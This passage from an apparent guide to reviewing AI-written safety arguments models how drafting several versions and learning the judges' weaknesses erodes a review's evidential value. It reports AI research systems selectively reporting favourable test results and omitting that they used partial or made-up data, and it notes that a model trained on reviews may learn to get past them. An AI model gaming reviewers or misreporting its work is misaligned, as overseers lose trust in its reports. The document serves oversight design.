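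Most pairs of reviews are partly dependent. Suppose the second review repeats the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half. Once the first review has accepted an argument, the second accepts it too in 85% of cases if it is sound (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70) and 60% if it is unsound (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20). The second acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.60 = 1.4, which raises the probability that the argument is sound from 60% to 68%, a third of the gain that an independent review would have brought.

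A coordinator can estimate this from arguments with planted flaws. Among the flawed arguments that the first review accepted, the coordinator calculates what fraction the second also accepts, then does the same for the sound ones. The ratio of those two fractions is the correct multiplier.

The safeguards within one review are even less independent of each other than two reviews are. Multiplying six ratios of 3.5 would raise 30% to 99.9%, but only independent steps can be combined this way. In the review of the detector memo, the same three people recorded the beliefs, scored the rubric and read the rebuttal, so a gap that all three overlooked would affect all of those steps. Measuring one ratio for the whole review is therefore better. The experiment is the most independent step, though it still depends on someone thinking of the right thing to test.

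### When the author can choose among drafts

So far the author has submitted one text. Suppose instead that the model writes ten drafts and submits them in turn until one passes. If the argument is unsound, each draft has an 80% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89.

A sound argument is almost always accepted. The ratio falls from 3.5 to about 1.1 (1 / 0.89), and an accepted argument has a 32% chance of being sound, barely higher than before the review.

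| Drafts allowed | Unsound arguments accepted | Sound arguments accepted | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 91% | 2.5 | 52% |
| 3 | 49% | 97% | 2.0 | 46% |
| 5 | 67% | 99.8% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 100% | 1.1 | 32% |

The table assumes that all drafts make the same argument, that the verdict on each draft is independent of the others, and that the coordinator ignores the failures. If the judges gave every draft the same verdict, extra drafts would do no harm and the ratio would stay at 3.5. But if the author learned from each rejection which weakness to hide, the true figures could be worse.

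Developers have used this kind of choice. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, under rules that let some developers publish only their best score. To see how much scores could differ by luck alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The team recommends publishing every score and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

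The same two remedies work for arguments. Limiting the author to two submissions keeps the figure at 52%, but the limit is useless if the author can rehearse in private with a copy of the judge model. So the author also has to hand over a log of every draft, including unsubmitted ones.

With a log, the coordinator can count earlier rejections as evidence. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, so an acceptance after two rejections has a combined ratio of 3.5 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.49. That lowers the chance that the argument is sound from 30% to 17%. This calculation applies only if the author reworded the same argument. A draft that closes a real gap is a different argument, and the coordinator can tell whether it does by comparing the claims in the two versions.

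*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) shows that a finished paper can hide problems in the research behind it. The study examined two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Each system produces several candidate experiments and chooses which to report. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' test results, the systems tended to pick whichever candidate now had good test results, even if its training results were poor. Some of the papers also failed to mention that the system had used only part of the data or had made up its own. A model that looked for such problems in the papers alone was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

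Changing the judges helps only after a draft has passed. New judges for every draft would give the author a fresh chance each time, which is the situation in the table. Resubmissions should therefore go back to the same judges, and a new panel should see only the draft that finally passes. If the new panel's errors are independent, its acceptance raises the probability from 32% to 63%, even after ten drafts.

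Training is the extreme case, because a developer who rewards a model for passing the review lets it try thousands of drafts, and the model may learn what gets past these particular judges. The developer should therefore keep some checks out of training, such as one panel, one critic and one experiment, and use each only for a final verdict, not to pick a winner, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmark.

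### How to report the verdict

The coordinator can report one of three verdicts:

- **Accepted:** the argument is good enough for one named use, such as a particular release. Another use needs another review.
- **Rejected:** the argument doesn't support its conclusion to the degree claimed. The conclusion may still be true.
- **Undecided:** an important premise remains unchecked, or the judges still disagree about one.

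The developer should decide in advance what happens after an undecided verdict, or people will treat the verdict as permission. It should block a release, as a rejection would, but a cheap experiment can go ahead.

How sure the judges must be to accept an argument depends on how much damage each kind of mistake would do. If relying on an unsound argument would do 20 times as much damage as rejecting a sound one, they should accept only when the chance that the argument is sound is above 20/21, or about 95%. Starting from a 30% chance, three reviews with a ratio of 3.5 each would fall just short of that, even if they were independent. A developer who has to act on weaker support can lower the required level by limiting the damage an unsound argument could do, for instance by releasing the system to a few users first.

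The report's wording shouldn't claim more than the review established. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". So the report should say that three specialists found the argument sound, not that the developer has verified it. Judges should also sign their reasons, because the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

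At the end of the first week, the report on the detector memo might read:

> The verdict is undecided. Three judges put the probability that the conclusion is true between 15% and 30%. An engineer reproduced the detector's hit rate, but nobody has checked whether a slight shift below the threshold is harder to learn than honesty, or whether the results will hold for the next system. The author wrote four drafts and submitted one. The verdict will change to "rejected" if small models trained with the penalty keep lying.

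The coordinator should keep the unchecked premises from all reviews in one list. If several accepted arguments rely on the same premise, they may fail together, as in the UK AI Security Institute's example of the ten papers. When an experiment refutes a premise, the judges can use the list to find which acceptances they have to reopen.
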